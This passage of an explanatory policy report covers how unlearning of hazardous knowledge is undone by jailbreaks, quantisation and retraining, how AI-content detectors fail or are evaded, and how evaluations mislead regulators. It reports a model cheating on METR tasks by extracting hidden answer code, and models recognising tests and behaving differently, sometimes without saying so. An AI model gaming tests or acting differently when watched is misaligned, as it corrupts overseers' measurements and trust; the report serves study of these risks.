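Guessing would give 25% on each test. The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B left its biosecurity score between 45% and 60%, and all reduced its general knowledge more than CUT did. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU can also lower the biosecurity score without greatly reducing the MMLU score.

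However, CUT greatly reduced Zephyr's accuracy in introductory virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the knowledge it was meant to remove. A hospital or a security team might find the unlearned model much less useful than they would expect from its average MMLU score.

Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge that the models might still be hiding. They trained simple classifiers called linear probes to read the correct answers from the models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They then ran an automated attack on Yi-34B, using one biosecurity question and one cybersecurity question. The attack got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing.

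These tests went beyond multiple-choice questions but included attacks on only two prompts, a very small sample. The probes show only that a simple classifier couldn't find the answers in the altered activations, so more training might still restore them. Li and colleagues state that CUT does not prevent people from teaching an open model the hazardous information again.

The work was aimed at policymakers from the start. The launch post, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, opens with the White House executive order on AI and its concern about biological, cyber and chemical weapons, and states that the method "removes hazardous knowledge". The conference abstract says more cautiously that unlearning "may be a concrete path towards reducing malicious use from LLMs". In May 2024 the interim scientific report for the AI Seoul Summit, which Bogen and colleagues quote, told governments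 that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities". The evidence in *The WMDP Benchmark* supports the narrower claim that two models did little better than guessing on a set of multiple-choice questions after unlearning.

### What later tests recovered

Researchers have since recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge in several ways. Changing the question is often enough, according to studies cited by Yoon and colleagues, including Lynch and colleagues (2024) and Łucki and colleagues (2025). A tester may paraphrase the question, ask it in another language, mix it with other questions, or use a jailbreak prompt, which is written to get around a model's safeguards.

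Other tests change the model itself. Bogen and colleagues report that researchers took a model that had unlearned information about biological hazards, trained it further on harmless, unrelated text, and found that it could answer dangerous questions again. The unrelated text contained none of the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This is stronger evidence than retraining a model on dangerous text, which might teach it the material afresh.

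Testers who do use relevant text need a comparison, and Yoon and colleagues recommend applying the same extra training to a model that was never trained on the data being unlearned. If only the unlearned model recovers the knowledge, the unlearning did not fully remove it.

Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that quantisation can also bring knowledge back. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely to save memory, and many people use it without intending to defeat a safeguard. This rounding may undo unlearning if the method changed the weights only slightly. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and quantisation rounds weights to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears.

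Unlearning methods have also fallen short of the strict goal. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) added harmful examples to training data, then tried to remove their effects with existing methods. The unlearned models often kept the resulting faults, which a model retrained without the examples would not have. This happened across several attack types and model designs.

Despite these results, unlearning could be enough to stop a casual user, who may get no useful answer to an ordinary question in English. But anyone who can download the weights may have little trouble recovering the knowledge with a round of unrelated training.

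Newer research has tried to make unlearning more precise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection* argues that RMU disturbs a model too crudely, because dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap inside it. *Don't Forget It!* objects that nobody can interpret RMU's changes to the weights and that RMU needs a lot of computing. But the paper measures forgetting with WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions, so a better score would still be evidence of suppression rather than removal.

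### Leaving the data out before training

Developers can instead remove dangerous text before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) studied this approach, called pretraining-data filtering, which applies the strict definition in advance. A document that was never in the training data can't have influenced the weights, so neither quantisation nor unrelated training can bring it back. Someone who wants the missing knowledge has to supply it. That makes filtering a more promising protection than unlearning for models that people can download.

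The filter still has to find the right documents. Bogen and colleagues note, for example, that a model might work out the formula of a toxic molecule from high-school chemistry. Filtering out only the most dangerous papers could leave enough for the model to infer the rest, while removing all chemistry would make the model useless to students.

Filtering also doesn't control what users add later. They can paste a dangerous document into a prompt and ask the model to explain it, or let the model find the document with a search tool. Bogen and colleagues note that the model may then reason about the information as if it had never been removed. Li and colleagues point out that users can also put the knowledge back by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data).

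Cost is the main obstacle to filtering for existing models, because a developer would have to retrain them from scratch. Bogen and colleagues describe this as often prohibitively expensive. A developer also can't recall copies of an unfiltered model that people have already downloaded.

### Removal, suppression and legal aims

Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression are different goals and that neither, by itself, achieves a law's purpose. For example, if a company used someone's personal data without consent, that person may be entitled to have it deleted. A filter that hides the person's name would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly requires removal. But even a model retrained without the data might infer the person's illness from similar patients' records and details in a user's prompt.

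Copyright raises a similar problem. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Some of these were people's own photographs that showed Mickey Mouse, so the model could still draw something that a court might find too similar to Disney's work. A developer could add a filter to block such pictures, but the filter would need to recognise Mickey Mouse and might also block lawful parodies.

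Sometimes the law requires only suppression. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on people's requests for Google to remove search results about them. Bogen and colleagues explain that Google had to stop showing the results in the relevant countries but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information.

Whether unlearning dangerous knowledge prevents harm also depends on the user. A model might explain one harmless chemical reaction to somebody who already has the rest of a dangerous recipe. Removing the recipe from the model wouldn't prevent that, and a filter on its outputs might not flag the explanation. Bogen and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to decide what counts as a reasonable effort for each purpose, and to treat unlearning as one tool among several.

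If a law required developers to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge without specifying how, one company might retrain its model while another taught its model to refuse some questions, and both could claim to have complied.

### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the strict goal and use terms such as suppression, editing or refusal for everything else. By their definition, WMDP does not measure unlearning, because it has no defined set of training documents to remove and no retrained model for comparison. They class *Who's Harry Potter?* as knowledge editing because it overwrites old associations with new ones.

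Yoon and colleagues object that researchers describe their aim as deleting data, then offer low scores on a question test as proof. They acknowledge a reasonable opposing view, that the public mainly needs the model not to reveal dangerous information, so a safety team that reliably prevents such answers has succeeded, whatever remains in the weights. They agree that preventing disclosure is valuable and often sufficient. Retraining a leading model to check for strict equivalence may also be unaffordable.

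TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, originally compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Several later papers used TOFU but dropped this comparison and counted a failure to reproduce the answers in that data as success. A model that refused every question could then do well, even if it behaved nothing like the retrained one.

The opposing view is stronger for safety than for data protection. A model retrained without a particular set of virology papers might still answer dangerous questions using what it learned from other sources. It would satisfy the strict definition and still be unsafe. Safety depends more on how much skill, data and computing power someone would need to extract the knowledge, which neither definition measures.

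Yoon and colleagues would accept, as a compromise, keeping the broad term with qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", as long as each is tied to a specific guarantee and suitable evidence. That would serve policymakers well enough even if researchers never settle on one word, because policymakers need to know whether a claim covers the training data, the model's answers or its resistance to further training.

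### Where suppression is still useful

Suppression is most useful when a company runs the model on its own computers and users can only send it questions, so they can't quantise the model, alter its activations or train it on other text. The company can also add filters around the model, watch for new jailbreaks and change its defences when one succeeds. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for this setting, as a protection against jailbreaks.

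They also suggest giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved virologists and security researchers use the original under strict rules. This would reduce the harm to people who need the knowledge for legitimate work, but the company would have to verify its customers' identities and intentions.

The company should test the version of the model that it serves. If it quantises the model to save money, a test of the full-precision model may miss knowledge that quantisation has restored. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, it needs to repeat the test after their training, and may need to repeat the unlearning as well, because even harmless customer data could bring the old answers back.

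Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't make users keep a filter, and it can't repeat the unlearning on copies that people have trained further.

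## Do detectors that pass laboratory tests work on real content?

Unlike watermarking and unlearning, forensic detectors don't need the cooperation of a model's developer, and many institutions adopted them quickly. In 2023 Times Higher Education reported that Turnitin, whose software checks students' work for plagiarism, had run its AI detector on 65 million essays in three months.

### How a detector is trained and scored

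Developers usually train a detector to tell apart two collections of files, one made by people and one made by AI. For example, OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic. Matching the topics stops the classifier from using subject matter to tell the collections apart. Other detectors measure a text's perplexity and treat very predictable writing as a sign of AI.

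The detector gives each new file a score and flags the file if the score is above a threshold that the operator chooses. The true positive rate is the share of AI files it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human files it flags. As with a watermark detector, raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more AI files through.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI file scores higher than a randomly chosen human file. Suppose two AI files score 0.9 and 0.4, and two human files score 0.6 and 0.1. The AI file scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags one AI file and wrongly flags one human file. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags the same AI file and no human files, although the AUC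 is the same.

All three measures describe a detector's performance on a particular set of files. A classifier learns whatever separates its two training collections, including accidental differences in how they were gathered. If every photograph came from a phone and every AI image came straight from a generator, the classifier might learn to recognise phone cameras. It would then do well on test images gathered the same way but badly on scanned photographs.

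### Text detectors in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released its classifier for AI-written text on 31 January 2023. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and could be extremely confident in a wrong answer when a text was unlike its training data. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

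OpenAI's own test had already shown that the detector missed about three quarters of AI text, so this was not a case of a detector that did well in the laboratory and then failed in use. The company released it partly to learn whether such an imperfect tool was useful.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) found that a detector's false positive rate can depend heavily on who is writing. The study ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was 61.22% for the TOEFL essays and 5.19% for the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

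Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and grammar, which makes their sentences easier to predict. The two groups of writers also differed in age, country and assignment, so the comparison alone doesn't prove this explanation. But Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the false positive rate fell to 11.77%. When they had it simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose to 56.65%. ChatGPT edited both sets, so its involvement can't explain why the rate fell for one and rose for the other.

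The same weakness made the detectors easy to fool. They flagged as many as 100% of 31 college admission essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after ChatGPT rewrote the essays in more literary language. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an old model even then, so the 61% figure shouldn't be applied to current products. The figure does show that a low average error rate can hide a very high one for a particular group.

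In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested twelve detectors on a much larger scale. They had eleven language models write counterparts to about 15,000 human documents of eight kinds, including news, recipes and poetry. With different generation settings and eleven kinds of alteration, this produced more than six million texts. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human documents, then measured how much AI text it caught. ZeroGPT could not be set to 5% because its false positive rate never fell below 16.9%.

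The results for three of the stronger detectors show how much the share of AI text they caught depended on the test:

| Detector | ChatGPT | Mistral 7B, base model | All eleven models | All models, with look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99.4% | 28.9% | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| Originality | 98.2% | 71.0% | 85.0% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars | 99.6% | 62.3% | 79.6% | 37.7% |

The last column shows the results after the testers replaced some letters with look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". This attack requires only a simple script and no knowledge of the detector. It ruined Originality's performance but barely affected GPTZero's. Paraphrasing, however, raised Originality's score from 85.0% to 96.7%.

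The detectors failed even without an attack. A repetition penalty, an ordinary setting that discourages a model from reusing words, lowered accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, the detector Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 wrote with its most predictable settings, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote with random sampling and the penalty. A company that tested only those GPT-4 articles could truthfully have reported 100% detection.

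Dugan and colleagues could set the false positive rate at 5% because they knew which documents people had written. A school doesn't know this about the essays it receives, so it can't check whether a detector's advertised rate applies to its own students.

### Images, audio and video

In December 2019 Facebook and several partners launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition with $1 million in prizes. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI, and most in this competition were videos in which one person's face replaced another's. The organisers filmed 3,426 paid actors and made more than 100,000 clips from the footage, according to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020). Competitors could see their models' scores on a public test of 4,000 videos. The organisers then ranked the models on 10,000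 videos that no competitor had seen.

The best model on the public test was right 82.56% of the time, according to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). On the hidden videos, a different model won with 65.18%, and none of the 2,114 participants reached 70%. The hidden set included videos from the internet, difficult cases such as makeup tutorials, and kinds of distortion missing from the public test. Both sets had the same proportion of fakes, so the mix of real and fake videos doesn't explain the lower scores.

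The organisers drew both discouraging and encouraging conclusions. Meta AI emphasised that the ranking had changed significantly: the five winners had placed 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public test. Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook's researchers also saw that models that did well on the public videos tended to do well on the hidden ones, and took this as a sign that the techniques would carry over to real deepfakes. These observations are compatible, since 37th out of 2,114 is still in the top 2%. The public test predicted the models' relative performance fairly well but was a poor guide to their accuracy.

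In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors only on material that people had come across and found suspicious. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Seven people labelled it by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of manipulation, and discarded anything whose authenticity they couldn't determine.

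They tried three open-source detectors for each medium and compared the results with the detectors' performance on the older data their developers had used. They also tested 22 commercial detectors, in the latest versions available in December 2024. The AUC columns below are averages of the three open-source detectors:

| Medium | AUC on older test data | AUC on circulated content | Accuracy of best commercial detector |
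|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 82% |

The open-source detectors did little better than guessing. The paper's abstract reports a 50% fall in AUC for video, but its detailed results show a fall of about 41%. The difference matters little, because an AUC of 0.55 is close to useless.

People who make fake recordings often add background music, which reduced the audio detectors' accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Video detectors did worse when only one of several faces was fake, or when someone had altered an object rather than a face, because most are built on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout. Further training on part of the new collection greatly improved the audio and video detectors. The best open-source video detector then reached 75% accuracy and the best open-source audio detector 86%, close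 to the commercial products. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the commercial products' advantage comes mainly from better training data.

The test was probably harder than everyday use, because people tend to submit files they can't judge for themselves, while a platform that scans every upload would also see many obvious cases. In other ways the test was lenient. Chandra and colleagues left a file out of a detector's score if the detector couldn't process it, for instance because it found no face. They also relied partly on commercial audio detectors to label recordings they couldn't trace, so the 89% for audio may be too high. These figures are nearly two years old, and both generators and detectors have changed since.

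### Newer tests

The strongest recent results are for text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a working paper not yet peer-reviewed, tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one. The test used 1,992 human passages, including news articles, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, all written before 2020. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote matching passages of similar length.

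With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed between 0.3% and 2.9% of the AI ones. Originality flagged only 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. The open-source detector flagged 95% of the human passages, so it would do more harm than good in a teacher's hands. Evaluating AI text detectors as a group would hide these differences.

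Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites text to avoid detection. GPTZero then missed around half or more of the texts in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. This is evidence that AI text can be detected even after such rewriting. But StealthGPT was an off-the-shelf product used with default settings, and its makers had not designed it specifically to beat Pangram.

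Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, and none were student essays. The paper does not report results for non-native writers separately, so it can't show whether these detectors have the bias that Liang and colleagues found. Even a perfect score on 1,992 passages is statistically compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.15%. At Turnitin's volume of 65 million essays in three months, that rate could produce almost 100,000 false flags.

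One concern is that images lose quality as people compress and repost them. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition on images that the organisers had degraded. Competitors got the public test images only 24 hours before the deadline, and the organisers then ran the leading entries on a private set. The ranking hardly changed, which suggests that nobody had tailored a detector to the public images. The stable ranking doesn't establish how accurate the detectors were, because every entry could have lost ten percentage points of accuracy and kept its place.

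General-purpose AI models can also act as detectors. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six of them on 50 photographs of faces and 350 AI images from seven recent generators. Given a photograph and an AI image side by side, GPT-5.2 picked out the fake 82.5% of the time on average, and 97.9% for the generator whose images it detected best. This task is easier than most real ones because exactly one of the two images is known to be fake, so guessing would be right half the time. Fifty photographs are also too few to measure a low false positive rate.

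Salamon and colleagues also found that Gemini's accuracy at recognising its own images was 10% lower when the images carried Google's invisible watermark, possibly because adding the watermark removes some of the visible flaws that Gemini would otherwise detect.

### Why most flags can be wrong

An operator who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all files that really are AI-made. If the base rate is π, the true positive rate s and the false positive rate f, the share of flags that are correct is

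$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a publisher receives 1,000,000 texts and 5% are AI-written. OpenAI's classifier would catch 26% of the 50,000 AI texts, or 13,000. It would also flag 9% of the 950,000 human texts, or 85,500. Only 13,000 of its 98,500 flags would be correct, or about 13%.

A much better detector has the same problem when fakes are rare. If 0.1% of files are fake, a detector that catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine files will find 990 of the 1,000 fakes in a million files. It will also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine files, so about 9% of its flags will be correct.

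The table adds two more cases, one of which uses GPTZero's results on text by Claude Sonnet 4 in Jabarian and Imas's test:

| Detector | Base rate | Correct flags per million files | False flags per million files | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 (catches 26%, wrongly flags 9%) | 5% | 13,000 | 85,500 | 13% |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 50% | 130,000 | 45,000 | 74% |
| GPTZero, 2025 (catches 99.2%, wrongly flags 0.7%) | 5% | about 49,600 | about 6,700 | 88% |
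| Hypothetical (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |

OpenAI's classifier does far better in the second row than in the first only because half the texts in the second row are AI-written. Test sets often contain a similarly high share of fakes, which makes detectors look more reliable than they would be on an ordinary platform. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, for example, 99% of the best commercial image detector's flags were correct, but roughly 63% of the test images were fake. If only 1% of a platform's images were fake and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about 30% to 55% of its flags would be correct. The range is wide because the published figures are rounded.

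Operators often don't know their base rate. Bengio and colleagues find that people use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, but that systematic data on how common this is remains limited. Without the base rate, a vendor can report a detector's error rates accurately but can't tell a customer what share of its flags will be correct.

When fakes are rare, it also takes a large test to show that a detector is good enough. If 0.1% of files are fake and an operator wants 90% of flags to be correct, the false positive rate can be no higher than about 1 in 9,000. To support that claim with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run the detector on about 27,000 genuine files with no false flags. Those files would also have to resemble the operator's own, which is harder to achieve than collecting enough of them.

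### Which uses can tolerate these errors

Detectors are most useful for triage, where people use flags only to choose which files to check first. In the example where 9% of flags are correct, a newsroom would check 10,980 files instead of a million, and about one in eleven would be fake instead of one in a thousand. At five minutes a file, this would take 915 hours. That may be worth the time when a newsroom is looking for election forgeries, but not when a website is looking for AI-written restaurant reviews.

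The reviewer needs evidence other than the detector's score. A journalist can look for the original of a suspicious clip and compare the two, as the labellers for *Deepfake-Eval-2024* did. A teacher can ask a student for drafts and discuss the essay with them. Somebody who only rereads the essay with the score in mind may defer to the score.

Even when used for triage, OpenAI's classifier would have missed 37,000 of the 50,000 AI texts in the publisher's pile, so the publisher could not have assumed that the unflagged texts were written by humans.

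Researchers can also use an unreliable detector to estimate how much AI text a large collection contains, without judging any single text. In the same example, the classifier flags 9.85% of the pile. Subtracting the 9% false positive rate, then dividing by the 17-point difference between that rate and the 26% true positive rate, gives the correct share of 5%. But the method is very sensitive to errors in those rates. If a researcher believes the false positive rate is 8% instead of 9%, the estimate roughly doubles to 10%.

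Automatic penalties are different because each false flag harms someone. OpenAI advised against using its classifier as a primary decision-making tool. Liang and colleagues strongly cautioned against using detectors to assess students, and Dugan and colleagues opposed any disciplinary use. Those warnings concerned older detectors, but even a low error rate is a problem when a university tests the same people repeatedly. If a student submits 50 honest essays during a degree and each has a 0.7% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is about 30%, assuming the errors are independent. If the errors depend on writing style, the same students will be falsely accused repeatedly while others never are.

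Penalties also tend to miss students who plan to cheat, since they can run their essays through a humanizer to avoid detection. Honest students have no reason to take precautions against being flagged.

Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions first decide how many false accusations they can accept, then set the detector's threshold to stay below that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector they tested that still caught nearly all AI text. This is a sensible way to choose a detector, and it makes the institution responsible for the trade-off. But the institution would need to check that the detector stays below the limit on its own students' writing, including that of non-native speakers.

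Even when a detector correctly flags AI use, the writer may not have broken a rule. A university might allow students to correct their grammar with AI but forbid them to generate whole essays. Jabarian and Imas note that detectors can't yet reliably identify the stage at which a writer used AI, so the university would still have to find out how the student used it.

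## What does a laboratory evaluation tell a regulator about a deployed model?

People use detectors to judge single files and evaluations to judge whole AI models, usually before release. Suppose a developer reports that its new model answered 80% of the questions on a virology test correctly. A regulator wants to know whether releasing the model could help somebody start an epidemic. To answer that from the score, she has to make three inferences.

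The regulator must first infer that the score reflects a capability (something the model can do) or a tendency (something it is inclined to do). That would be a mistake if the training data included the questions or the answer key was wrong. She must then infer that the model will behave the same way with users as it did with testers, although users may ask different questions and the model may respond differently to prompts that look like a test. Finally, she must infer that this behaviour would lead to harm. This may not follow, since correct answers about virology are of little use to someone who can't understand them or do the laboratory work.

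If a regulator is 80% sure of each of three inferences and the possible errors are independent, she can be only about 51% sure that all three hold.

### From a score to a capability

SWE-bench Verified tests programming ability with 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the project's code, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct only if it passes all of a set of automated tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and developers came to report scores on it routinely when they released new models. OpenAI tracks programming ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models need stronger safeguards, so errors in such scores matter for safety.

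By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 cases, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One problem, for example, required a function name, "get_annotation", that the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for work that the description hadn't requested.

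A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score a model was likely to earn legitimately. These flaws made models look less capable than they were.

OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced original fixes or exact wording from some of the problems, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number. The models must have learned this material in training.

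Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six points the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected real improvements in programming, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Since the engineers reviewed only problems that o3 had difficulty solving, the audit doesn't establish how many of the other 362 are sound.

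The benchmark had these flaws even though three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI published it. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and leading models' scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro for similar flaws.

A model can also exploit weaknesses in a test while taking it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

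The result depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none stated |

The lowest of the three estimates puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

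No scoring rule would have solved the problem. A model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown whether it could have written the program itself, so scoring the attempt as either a success or a failure requires an assumption. Discarding these attempts avoids the assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The right rule also depends on the risk. Someone worried about cyberattacks may care more about Sol's skill at finding the hidden code than about its ability to write the program.

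METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was not significantly more capable than other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, OpenAI drew the compatible conclusion that Sol did not reach even the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's conclusion may well be right, but a regulator should know that it isn't based on the time horizon and that OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

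### From the test to ordinary use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model also acts on the difference, testers may see behaviour that users won't. The model might refuse a dangerous request because it looks like a test, or do something destructive because it treats the situation as a simulation without consequences.

Testers first noticed evaluation awareness in what models wrote. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). It also cites Anthropic's report that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

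Counting these remarks can be misleading, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK's AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, in two ways. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give the results:

| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
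| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The models' ability to identify a test had more than tripled, but someone who read only their unprompted remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen by about four-fifths.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use by asking them directly. They showed twelve models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, with questions such as whether the conversation seemed intended for real-world application or for assessment. They chose up to five questions for each model, because wording that worked well on one model could fail on another. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

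These scores show what models can do when asked, so they probably overstate how often a model would recognise a test unprompted. The question might also affect the answer, and a model could answer dishonestly. The scores also depend on the transcripts used. Every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Public transcripts may also differ from a given company's private traffic.

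Researchers can examine a model's internal activations instead of asking it whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use these activations to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in each of six models, with an AUC above 0.7. This shows that the two kinds of prompt produce different activations, but not whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test, which a tester needs to know before trusting its response.

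Donnelly and colleagues built a model to study that harder problem. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised a test, and to leave any mention of the test out of its reasoning. Using the sign as a label for each answer, they tried to predict from the model's activations when it would appear. They tested ten classifiers and two other families of methods, none of which had access to the sign's meaning, and none consistently beat chance. They studied only one specially trained model, so developers may get better results with methods fitted to their own models. But a regulator shouldn't assume that anyone can already read unspoken evaluation awareness from a model's activations.

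A model's awareness that it is being evaluated matters less if it doesn't change what the model does, and there is mixed evidence on whether it does. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment in which they added reasoning about evaluation to models' written thoughts or removed it. Donnelly and colleagues report that this changed how often the models took covert actions, so awareness was a cause of the behaviour in that setting. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

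Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Ordinary tests may therefore understate how readily the model would help a malicious user. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests that the model may generally recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. Suppressing that consideration would then weaken a safeguard that also works in real use.

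For the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again found only modest effects on behaviour, but called the trend worth watching. In June 2026 Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. The tests still have value, but nobody yet knows how much to adjust a score for evaluation awareness.

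Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by basing them on real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding tool. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Developers can also take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the new model write its own. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the original model's style affected how test-like the conversation seemed, even when the new model rewrote the last nine messages.

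Several evaluations in 2026 had effects outside their intended test environment, so the test set-up itself needs proof that it works safely in operation.

### From capability to harm

Leading models have outperformed experts on some benchmarks that test planning experiments, solving laboratory problems and recalling biological facts, which suggests that current models could help a novice a great deal. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability helped novices at a laboratory bench.

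The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

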